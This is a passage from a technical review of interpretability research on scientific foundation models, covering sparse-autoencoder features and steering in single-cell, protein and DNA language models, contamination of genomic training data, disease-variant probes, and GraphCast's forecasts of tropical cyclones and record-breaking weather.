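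The projections show that the decoder needs few directions for its current predictions. They do not establish whether more directions would improve the bad ones, and testing that would require widening the layer and retraining the decoder. Ridge regression has no such layer, and its PDC also falls to between 0.14 and 0.16 far from the training data, so the limit may lie in the training data or in the learned gene vectors. Measurement noise could also contribute. A knockdown with almost no effect leaves mostly noise, which resembles no training response and cannot be predicted by any model. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when they scored Tahoe-x1's predictions against single cells, since part of the link between distance and accuracy reflected the size of the response.

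As a practical remedy, they propose a confidence score that needs no new measurement. It is the cosine distance between the predicted change $\hat{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}_p$ and the nearest response $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_q$ in the training data:

$$d(p)=\min_{q}\left(1-\frac{\hat{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}_p\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}_q}{\|\hat{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}_p\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\Delta}_q\|}\right).$$

A predicted change of $(2,1,0)$ in three genes is at a distance of 0.05 from a training response of $(1,1,0)$. This is below the team's threshold of about 0.10, so a user would accept the prediction. The rank correlation between the score and PDC averaged 0.81 in magnitude, compared with 0.88 for the distance computed from the real response. In the liver cell line HepG2, a user applying the threshold would accept the prediction for *RPL6*, a ribosomal gene with many close relatives in the training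 data, and reject the one for *SNAPC5*, which the models predict poorly.

A decoder that wrongly copied a training response would also get a distance near zero, so the score works only if the decoder seldom does that. The score was less reliable when the team removed whole gene families from training. In that test, smaller distances were associated with better predictions in nine of 12 combinations of encoder and cell line, but not in the three that used RPE1 cells.

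### What the sparse autoencoder atlas contains

Kendiukhov looked for regulatory knowledge inside the models by training a TopK SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12, with 32 features active for each gene in a cell. The resulting atlas has 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

These totals mainly reflect the size of the dictionaries. Each Geneformer SAE has 4,608 features, so the 18 SAEs, one for each layer, have 82,944 in total, and all but 419 were active on the test data. Each SAE has four features per dimension of its layer, a ratio Kendiukhov set in advance. He interprets the total as more than 70 concepts per dimension of the model by dividing the features of all 18 layers by the width of one layer.

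To annotate a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they overlapped with known gene sets more than expected by chance. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of features matched at least one gene set in five databases. One feature is most active on *CDK1*, *CDC20* and other cell-division genes. The matches suggest that many features correspond to real biology, although the atlas has no random-network baseline for its SAEs. The matches are not evidence of regulation, because genes in the same pathway are often active together regardless of which gene regulates the others.

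Ablation shows that Geneformer uses some of these features. Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 to zero, one at a time, and compared the change in the output for genes in the feature's annotated set with the change for all other genes:

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|\text{mean change, annotated genes}|}{|\text{mean change, other genes}|}.$$

The median ratio of the change in a feature's annotated genes to the change in other genes was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features exceeded 2. The highest ratio was 114.5, but much of that is due to a near-zero denominator, since the feature changed its annotated genes by only −0.208 on average and the others by about 0.002. A feature for the mitotic spindle changed its annotated genes far more, by −2.799, but its ratio was only 7.6 because it also changed other genes. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2. That negative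 result is weak evidence because Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' expression values and set every gene to 1.0 in the ablation.

### Three of 48 transcription factors

The atlas's central test uses real knockdowns in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov chose 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a database of regulatory relationships. For each gene, he ran Geneformer on 20 cells in which that gene had been knocked down and compared the layer-11 features with those of control cells. If some features responded to the knockdown of a transcription factor, he tested whether the genes on which they were most active included more of the factor's known targets than chance would predict.

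At least one feature responded to 92 of the 100 knockdowns, but the responses matched known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%). The first SAEs were trained only on K562 cells, so Kendiukhov trained new ones on immune, kidney and lung cells as well. At the same layer, the responses then matched known targets for five of the 48 factors (10.4%), none of which were among the original three. He concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the SAE's training data.

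The low figures fit that conclusion, but they could also result from the test's design. An average of 2.54 features responded to each knockdown, and each feature has 20 genes, so a factor's targets could be found among at most about 50 genes on average. TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, and some of those it lists may not operate in leukaemia cells. A different dictionary size or number of active features might group genes differently. With only 20 cells per knockdown, the test may also miss weak responses.

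Kendiukhov could check for these problems by applying the same test directly to the measured expression changes, but the atlas does not report this comparison. If the test identified the targets of 30 factors from the raw data for the same 20 cells, Geneformer's features would clearly have lost information about regulation. If it identified the targets of only four, it would be too weak to support any conclusion about the model.

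The difference between three and five factors is also too small to interpret. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 17% and 5% to 22%. If each factor had a 5% probability of passing by luck, two or three of the 48 would be expected to pass even if the model had learned nothing about regulation. Both intervals fall below the 30% that Kendiukhov set as the criterion for success.

In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated features one at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. This gave 96,892 connections across four combinations of model, SAE and cell type. The connections are causal within the network, but they need not correspond to causes in a cell. Kendiukhov converted them into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 pairs with CRISPRi data.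 The predicted direction of change was correct for 56.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was 0.038. Of 599 genes tested for a match between predicted and measured targets, 36 passed at the 5% level, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

### Attribution in a simulated gene network

Incomplete databases are less of a problem if the researcher creates the gene network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes in two cellular contexts and knew every regulatory connection. For a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ of regulatory effects and an intervention $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$, they distinguish the direct effects $\mathbf{d}$ from the total effects $\mathbf{t}$ that remain when the cell has settled:

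$$\mathbf{d}=\mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\gamma},\qquad \mathbf{t}=-\mathbf{A}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\gamma}.$$

The second formula follows from setting the rate of change, $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\gamma}$, to zero. Suppose gene 1 activates gene 2 and gene 2 activates gene 3, each with strength 0.5, and every gene's level decays at rate 1. Lowering gene 1 by one unit eventually lowers gene 2 by 0.5 and gene 3 by 0.25, even though gene 1 has no direct effect on gene 3. A model could therefore predict all three changes correctly without containing any information about which gene directly regulates gene 3.

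The team used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find what the model's predictions depend on. LRP works backward through the layers, dividing an output among the inputs and giving each a positive or negative relevance score. With LRP, the team found that linear heads on frozen scGPT and Cell2Sentence models identify real blood and brain cell types largely from established marker genes. Among blood subtypes, correct predictions relied more on known markers than incorrect predictions did.

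Results for the simulated knockdowns were more mixed. The team scored each gene by the relevance of the perturbation input to the model's prediction for that gene. These scores matched the true network about as well as the model's predicted expression changes did, so LRP added little here to what a user can read from the output. Measured changes in the simulated cells matched the network much better than either. A second score, the relevance of the switched-off gene's normal expression, identified direct targets better than chance ($p = 0.001$, the lowest value possible with 999 control networks). The control networks were rewired so that every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. The second score did not identify whether an effect was positive or negative.

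LRP was more useful for judging individual predictions. The share of relevance assigned to the perturbation input had a rank correlation of 0.897 with prediction quality. The correlation was still 0.666 after adjustment for the size and spread of the predicted changes. This result applies to perturbations like those in training, on one simulated model.

In practice, biologists know only part of a regulatory network. The team simulated this by revealing, for each perturbation, which of the six most strongly responding genes were direct targets. All scores recovered the known targets better than two common controls, random targets and shuffled perturbations, but none did significantly better than the rewired networks. A gene with many regulators responds to many perturbations, so a method that simply lists responsive genes will beat random targets. The rewired networks help detect this because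 they preserve each gene's number of regulators. A similar control would be useful for the many gene pairs that circuit tracing proposes.

### Steering cells and removing technical effects

A steered single-cell model produces an altered expression profile or cell embedding. An early study, *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024), trained an SAE on embeddings of bone marrow cells and manually evaluated whether its features could steer samples towards biological programs. Later work uses numerical checks. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) amplified 14 features in Geneformer associated with the maturation of immune cells. Steering counted as successful if the output for an immature cell became more similar to the gene signature of mature cells. The direction of the shift depended on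 the layer. The signature comes from real cells, but no one observed the steered cells maturing.

Another target is technical effects, the non-biological differences between cells from different laboratories or sequencing runs, much like those between slides from different hospitals. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found sparse features for both biological and technical signals in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer, and reported that editing features can reduce the technical effects while preserving the core biological signal. These two goals can conflict, as they do in the batch correction of pathology embeddings, so a convincing check has to measure both. It should also include a laboratory whose data were not used to choose the features, since the pathology results of Witte and colleagues changed with the number of features removed and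 the type of tissue preparation.

The most detailed account of how such steering succeeds and fails concerns AIDO.Cell, another single-cell foundation model. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* trained SAEs on its 12th layer using a small public dataset of blood cells. About 64% of the features had significant biological annotations, compared with 34% for the raw activations. In the project notes *Steering single features* (2026), the researchers multiplied one feature's strength and tested which genes changed in the output. Doubling a B-cell feature raised B-cell signalling genes, and reversing its sign lowered them. But amplifying a feature labelled viral defence suppressed antiviral genes, so its label identified the right topic but not the direction of the effect.

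Changing a cell's identity is harder. *Steering cell identity* (2026) tried to turn CD4 T cells, which mostly help other immune cells, into CD8 T cells, which kill infected ones. An optimiser chose a multiplier $\alpha_i$ for every feature to move a cell's embedding $\mathbf{z}$ towards the average CD8 embedding $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, with a penalty meant to keep most multipliers near 1, where they have no effect. Of 1,144 CD4 cells, 931 (81%) moved closer to the CD8 average. Most moved only slightly, and the result is partly expected because the optimiser minimised this same distance.

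Gene expression is a stricter test. Among genes that differ between the two cell types and responded to the steering, 70% of those more active in CD8 cells and 65% of those less active changed in the right direction. These majorities come from genes that differ only slightly between the cell types. Among the 100 genes that differ most, no more than half changed in the right direction. *CD8A* and *CD8B*, which encode the receptor that CD8 cells are named after, barely changed, so an immunologist would probably still classify the steered profile as a CD4 cell.

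*Probing regulatory logic* (2026) tested whether AIDO.Cell encodes which gene controls another. The transcription factor TBX21 regulates *CXCR3*, *IFNG* and *TNF*, and all four genes are prominent in one sparse feature. The researchers steered this feature at the position of TBX21 and measured the change in each target, then steered it at each target's position and measured the change in TBX21. If the model encoded the direction of control, the first effect should have been much larger, but the two were roughly equal in 316 CD8 cells. The test covers only one transcription factor and three targets. It also steers a feature that all four genes share, which could hide an asymmetry that changing the input for TBX21 directly might reveal.

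## Protein and DNA models, data contamination and sequence design

Protein and DNA language models learn to fill in or continue biological sequences. Unlike gene-expression models, they can generate a new molecule's sequence letter by letter and score mutations in existing ones. Many of their sparse features match known biological annotations, and one such match led researchers to contamination in reference databases. Steering works in simple cases, but raising the probability of the intended letters does not prove that the resulting molecule would function.

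### From predicting letters to judging mutations

Biologists write proteins as chains of amino acids using 20 letters, and DNA as chains of nucleotides using four. ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, and Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA model from InstaDeep, learned to predict hidden letters from the letters on both sides. The review *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Unravel the Mystery of Life* (2025) lists Nucleotide Transformer's training data as the human reference genome and 850 genomes of bacteria and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, instead predicts each nucleotide from those before it. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained its larger version on 9.3 trillion nucleotides (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

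This training involves no disease labels. It is still informative about mutations because evolution tends to remove harmful ones, so a letter with a low probability in its context is often one that organisms could not tolerate. The usual score for a variant is the change in log-probability:

$$\Delta=\log p(\text{variant sequence})-\log p(\text{reference sequence}).$$

Suppose Evo 2 gives the reference letter a probability of 0.90 and the mutated letter 0.02, and the mutation also lowers the log-probability of the following letters by 0.5 in total. The score is then $\Delta=\ln(0.02/0.90)-0.5\approx-4.3$. A more negative score suggests a more disruptive mutation.

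Laboratories can check such scores with deep mutational scanning, which measures how well many variants of one protein or RNA work. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2's scores correlate with these measurements for bacterial and human proteins and for noncoding RNA.

A user designs a sequence by sampling letters from the same probabilities. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* prompts an earlier model, Evo, with part of a bacterial genome. Genes with related functions often lie close together there, so the sequence around a gene can serve as a description of what the new gene should do.

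### Matching sparse features to annotations

Protein databases mark binding sites, domains and other properties on individual amino acids, so researchers can test a feature's label against curated data. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the six layers of the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2. Each SAE expands a layer's 320 neurons to 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database, using 25,000 proteins to choose the matches and another 25,000 to test them.

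They scored each match with F1, which combines precision and recall as in the labelling of MAIRA-2's features. Ordinary recall penalises a feature that marks only a small part of a long domain, a section of a protein that folds as a unit. One feature is active on just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains. All its marks in the 45 test proteins were correct, so its precision was 1, but its recall per amino acid was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count recall per domain:

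$$P=\frac{\text{marked amino acids inside the annotation}}{\text{all marked amino acids}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{domains with a correct mark}}{\text{all domains}}.$$

The feature marks every domain, so its recall and F1 both become 1. If another feature marks 50 amino acids, 40 of them inside the annotation, and reaches 15 of 20 domains, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.77.

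This rule makes broad annotations easy to match. Suppose domains of 200 amino acids cover 40% of the data, and a feature is active on a random 5% of all amino acids. The feature will mark nearly every domain, so its recall is close to 1, its precision is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.57, above the 0.5 that Simon and Zou require for a match. However, their control is evidence against such chance matches, because SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights yielded no features that matched the Swiss-Prot concepts. Those SAEs did yield hundreds of features for single amino acids, but a network can pass on an amino acid's identity from its input without having learned anything.

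In the real model, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons, so the proportions are much closer, at about 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The features matched 143 distinct concepts and the neurons matched 15. This is better evidence that the features separate concepts that the neurons mix, although having more features also creates more chances for a match.

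In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) studied ESM-2 at the level of both whole proteins and single amino acids. Many whole-protein features corresponded to terms in the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of gene functions. The language model Claude labeled the features, some of which corresponded to enzyme families and proteins involved in smell and taste. Sparse features were more interpretable than neurons in all the SAEs the team trained and in its transcoders, a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input.

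Most features have no match in a database. *RumiFold* (2026), which trains a language model to fold proteins, compared its features with more than 9,000 concepts and could label 13.7% of the features, against 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. An unlabelled feature may still be meaningful, because the databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that as of 2025 the main collection of short protein motifs contained only about 350. Simon and Zou found a feature that marks one position in a motif called the Nudix box. The feature was strongly active on one protein that lacked the Nudix box annotation, and a second database confirmed that the protein has the motif.

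Language models can fill the gap, but they label any feature, meaningful or not. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 labelled all 16,384 features of an SAE for ESMC, a newer protein model. Simon and Zou tested labels written by Claude by asking it to predict from them how strongly 1,200 features would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.72.

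*Interpreting Evo 2*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an SAE on layer 26 of the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 32 layers. Goodfire used the same domain-level F1 to match features with genome annotations. It found features for protein-coding DNA, for the helices and sheets in the encoded proteins, and for prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterial genome.

An outside test suggests that such a label is accurate in fewer genomes than the best examples imply. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, applied Evo 2's prophage feature to new genomes. In some genomes the feature was active only in prophages, but in others it was noisy or active outside them. Its average Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2.

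Results for human DNA are also mixed. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Evo 2's sparse features were more interpretable than its raw embeddings in 42 of 55 evaluations. But *Hidden State Genomics*, which trained sparse autoencoders on all 24 layers of a Nucleotide Transformer model, found that labels based on correlation were inconsistent across layers and could not support causal claims.

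### A viral enhancer in a model trained without viruses

*Decode-gLM* (2025), an Oxford preprint, used sparse features to find a fault in training data. The team trained SAEs on several sizes of Nucleotide Transformer and matched their features to over 100 functional annotations. One of these was the enhancer of cytomegalovirus (CMV), a stretch of viral DNA that increases the activity of nearby genes, even though the models' developers had excluded viral genomes from the training data.

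A feature that responds to the enhancer does not prove that the enhancer was in the training data. Even an untrained network passes on some properties of its input, such as the proportion of each DNA letter. The virus relies on the human cell's proteins to read its genes, so its enhancer contains binding sites that also occur in human DNA. A feature for clusters of these sites could respond to the enhancer in a model that was never trained on viral DNA. The table shows how each step narrows the possibilities.

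| Step | Result | What could still explain the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Match features to annotations | A feature corresponds to the CMV enhancer | An untrained network's response, similar human DNA, or viral DNA in the training data |
| Probe a randomly initialised model | The features come from pretraining | Similar human DNA or viral DNA in the training data |
| Trace the signal to its source | Reference databases are contaminated | Mainly the contamination, perhaps helped by similar human DNA |

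Contamination here means foreign DNA in a database entry for another organism. Molecular biologists often put the CMV enhancer into plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells. If traces of a plasmid remain in a sample, the sequencing machine reads them along with the organism's DNA, and they can end up in the organism's published genome. The enhancer could plausibly have entered the training data this way, and a filter that excludes viruses by species name would not remove it. Retraining the model without the contaminated entries would test whether they alone produced the feature.

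The contamination could also inflate Nucleotide Transformer's score on any benchmark that treats the CMV enhancer as unfamiliar DNA.

Brixi and colleagues checked a similar exclusion in a different way. They had removed viruses that infect eukaryotes from Evo 2's training data, and afterwards Evo 2 predicted the genomes of such viruses poorly. Its scores also did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from viruses that infect humans. These checks show that the exclusion worked on the whole, but they could easily miss a short fragment. Perplexity, the measure they used for genomes, is

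$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_i\Bigr),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to the correct letter at position $i$ and $L$ is the length of the sequence. Guessing among four letters gives a perplexity of 4. If a model has memorised 500 letters of a 200,000-letter viral genome and guesses the rest, its perplexity is $4^{0.9975}\approx3.99$.

A sparse feature can expose such a fragment because it responds to one pattern instead of an average. But an SAE reveals contamination only if the contamination has its own feature and a matching annotation, so the data may still be contaminated even if an audit finds nothing.

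*Decode-gLM* also trained a second SAE on the decoder weights of the first to group related features. It found a more abstract feature related to several HIV annotations. Similar human DNA is harder to rule out as the cause of this feature, because HIV is a retrovirus and the human genome contains many remains of ancient retroviruses.

### Steering sequences and checking the results

Simon and Zou chose a simple steering target so that they could measure the effect. In collagen, the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position, and three features in ESM-2 respond to this pattern. They gave the model a seven-letter sequence with glycine in second place and the fifth letter hidden. They strengthened the three features only at the visible glycine and kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place. This raised the probability of glycine both there and at the hidden position. In longer sequences,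 the effect continued over several repeats but gradually weakened.

As a control, the team strengthened the three features that best detect glycine in general, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. This changed the prediction only at the position where they intervened. The effect at distant positions therefore depends on features for the repeating pattern rather than on glycine features in general. The team measured only ESM-2's own probabilities, so the experiment shows that the pattern is steerable but not whether a steered protein would fold.

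*Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same small model to generate sequences and steered them towards zinc finger domains, short folds that hold a zinc ion. A program can recognise the domain's typical amino acid pattern, but confirming that a new protein binds zinc requires an experiment.

The steering experiment in *Decode-gLM* has a better external standard. Aminoglycoside antibiotics act on the bacterial ribosome, and a known mutation in its 16S RNA, A1408G, makes bacteria resistant to them. Steering a feature related to antibiotic resistance moved Nucleotide Transformer's prediction towards this mutation. A 16S gene has about 1,500 letters, so it would be strong evidence of a specific effect if steering picked out A1408G from all of the roughly 4,500 possible single-letter mutations. The evidence would be much weaker if the researchers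 looked only at position 1408, because there are three possible substitutions there and random steering would favour the right one a third of the time.

Other studies have used separate models to judge the generated sequences. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) deals with protein regions that have no fixed shape. Its method uses sparse features in reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights, unlike steering. The team ran AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structure, on the generated sequences and recorded its confidence. Low confidence is typical of disordered regions, but also of random sequences, so it is weak evidence on its own. The team also calculated the share and arrangement of charged amino acids, which requires no second model.

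Goodfire reports only "early signs of life" in steering Evo 2 towards new protein structures, and says this is considerably more complex than steering a language model. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* makes a stronger claim, presenting the SAE as a way to generate specific DNA sequences.

Brixi and colleagues controlled Evo 2's output by search, without changing its activations. They used separate models to predict which parts of a generated sequence would be accessible to the cell's proteins, and guided generation towards the desired pattern. In their 2025 preprint, they arranged the accessible regions to spell short messages in Morse code. This kind of search can favour sequences that score well only because of errors in these models, so measuring accessibility in the laboratory is a much stronger test than predicting it again with the same models.

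Laboratory experiments support a method that changes the model's input. *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* replaces one letter of a DNA sequence and records how a model's probabilities change at every other position. If two letters pair in a folded RNA, changing one should alter the prediction for the other. The method found new RNA structures that experiments then confirmed. It also identified harmful variants better than a standard measure of how well evolution has conserved each position.

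### Explaining disease variants

ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants and their health effects, lists many variants whose effects are unknown. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* presents EVEE, a system built with the Mayo Clinic that predicts and explains the effects of variants. EVEE uses supervised probes on Evo 2's embeddings and no sparse autoencoder.

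One probe predicts whether a variant causes disease from the difference between the embeddings of the mutated and normal sequences. It computes how the components of this difference vary together along the sequence, information that averaging over positions would lose. For example, two components might have the values $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ at two positions in one sequence, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in another. The average is $(0.5,\,0.5)$ in both sequences, but the covariance is 0.25 in the first and −0.25 in the second.

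The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants, but part of such a score can come from recognising the type of variant. Suppose 80% of harmful variants cut a protein short, 80% of benign ones leave it unchanged, and the rest in both groups are missense variants, which replace one amino acid. Ranking the three types by severity would then give an AUROC of 0.98 without distinguishing harmful missense variants from benign ones. Goodfire reports that the probe also outperforms other methods across variant types, so it must do more than recognise the type.

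Missense variants alone are a harder test. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, posted on Goodfire's site under the name ching-goodfire, applies a similar probe to a protein model. Its test set of 12,565 variants shares no protein or group of related proteins with the training set, so the probe cannot score well by memorising which proteins are often linked to disease.

Evo 2 without a trained probe can do much worse. *Beyond the Black Box* scored variants of *ACVRL1*, a gene linked to a hereditary blood vessel disorder, by the change in Evo 2's log-probability. On 39 variants that all the tools could score, Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a specialised predictor for missense variants. Only 11 of the 39 were benign, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

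EVEE explains its predictions using further probes for known properties such as splice sites, where the cell cuts and joins RNA. It measures how much a variant changes each probe's output and gives the results to a language model, which writes an explanation. Another language model graded explanations for 154 well-documented variants, giving them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probe results.

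These explanations may not describe why EVEE predicts disease, because the disease probe might not use the properties that the other probes detect. Ablating the splice-site information, for instance, would test whether the disease probe uses it. Goodfire presents the explanations as hypotheses for experts to review and suggests that sparse autoencoders could reveal unannotated mechanisms.

*GOLF*, a 2025 study of the glaucoma gene myocilin, did use sparse features. It fitted a linear regression that uses ESM-2's features to predict the scores of EVE, another model that predicts harmful variants. The features with the largest weights help explain EVE's predictions, but they would also reproduce its mistakes. None of these studies establishes that sparse features improve the prediction of disease. A direct test would be to train one head on the sparse features and another on the full embedding,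 then compare them on patients' variants from genes excluded from both heads' training data.

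## The GraphCast weather model and tropical cyclones

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, has sparse features that track tropical cyclones, and strengthening one of them makes a forecast hurricane stronger. Over a moderate range of adjustments, the altered storm still satisfies basic physical balances, but this does not guarantee that it is correct. Separate accuracy tests suggest that GraphCast and similar models often underestimate extremes beyond those in their training data, although newer models now outperform physics-based forecasts in some of these tests.

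### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast receives the state of the atmosphere at two times, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later:

$$X^{t+1}=\text{GraphCast}(X^{t},X^{t-1}).$$

GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in 40 six-hour steps, using its own predictions as inputs for later steps. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that interpretability researchers study, which was trained on ERA5 weather data from 1979 to 2017.

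The model computes on a mesh that covers the globe. Its designers began with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and divided every face into four smaller triangles six times over. This gives 40,962 nodes, roughly 120 km apart. An encoder transfers the weather fields to the nodes, each of which holds a vector of 512 numbers. In each of 16 processor layers, every node $i$ then receives messages $\mathbf{m}$ from the nodes connected to it and updates its vector:

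$$\mathbf{v}_i^{l+1}=\mathbf{v}_i^{l}+F\Bigl(\mathbf{v}_i^{l},\,\sum_{j\to i}\mathbf{m}_{j\to i}\Bigr),$$

where $F$ is a small neural network. The mesh keeps the long connections of its coarser versions, so a distant weather system can influence a node within a few layers. A decoder converts the final vectors back into temperature, wind, pressure and other fields.

### Average skill and record-breaking weather

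Cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, according to Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. Suppose a model has a typical error of 1 everywhere else and 3 inside cyclones. Its root-mean-square error over the globe is

$$\sqrt{0.995\times1^2+0.005\times3^2}\approx1.02,$$

so tripling the error in every cyclone on Earth raises the global figure by only 2%.

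The training objective can also lead the model to underpredict extremes. Squared error is smallest on average when a model predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature has an 80% chance of being 36 °C and a 20% chance of being 42 °C, the best prediction by this measure is 37.2 °C. If the local record is 40 °C, the model will not forecast a new record, despite the 20% chance of one.

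Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how much cyclone forecasts depend on similar storms in the training data by removing strong cyclones from the data and retraining a model (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). Gray swans are extreme events that are plausible but have not yet occurred. Retraining separates the effect of missing examples from other causes of weak forecast storms, such as a coarse grid, which would affect both versions of the model. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues cite this study as part of the evidence that AI models underestimate the most intense storms (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026).

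Zhang and colleagues tested existing models on weather outside the training range. They counted a heat or wind record wherever the temperature or wind at a grid point in 2018 or 2020 exceeded every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and a cold record wherever the temperature fell below every such value. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

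Across all weather on land, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit, while HRES's errors grew much less. The event counts overstate the independent evidence because one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points.

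AI models can predict some events that are unprecedented in a region. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 well, and that similar past extremes in other regions may explain this. But when a cyclone is stronger than any in the training data, the model has no comparable storm from any region to learn from.

### How newer models and other scores change the ranking

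An evaluation restricted to days on which a record occurred ignores false alarms, so a model that predicted a record every day could do well. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by also scoring the cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still ranked first. However, in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested operational versions of the AI models on records in 2022, at lead times from one to ten days, and found that the ranking depends on which score is used.

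| Model | Heat records missed | Predicted heat records that did not occur | Wind records missed | Predicted wind records that did not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES misses the fewest records, but about two-thirds of the heat records it predicts do not occur. On a score that counts false alarms, the AI models do better than HRES at longer lead times. However, that score can penalise a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C is penalised 1 point, while a forecast of 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C is penalised 3. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in how often they predict them.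 A forecaster could in principle correct for this. Someone who uses GraphCast's output without that correction would miss 70% of heat records, and for a warning service a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm.

The newest AI models avoid part of the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day that a user can turn into probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 reduced the error of the predicted probabilities for record heat by 24%, and WeatherGen by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

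These figures depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for that year and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models do clearly better against the operational analysis, on which their developers had fine-tuned them, but not consistently better against ERA5. They also do better against weather station data, which neither model trained on directly, but by smaller margins of 10% and 7% at three days. Wessel and colleagues accept that the models may still have trouble extrapolating, and they leave open whether their result extends to cyclones.

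Chalumeau and colleagues tested that on 178 hurricane-strength cyclones. For the 2025 season, they compared FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble. FGN gave the observed position a higher probability density for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough usable tracks. It still predicted peak winds that were too weak, as did the operational version of GenCast, another Google DeepMind model. Part of this error may come from the ERA5 training data, which also underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones.

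Average accuracy can also hide a model's failures on unusual cyclone tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons (2025)* reports that Pangu-Weather predicts cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but does poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Sparse features in the middle of the network

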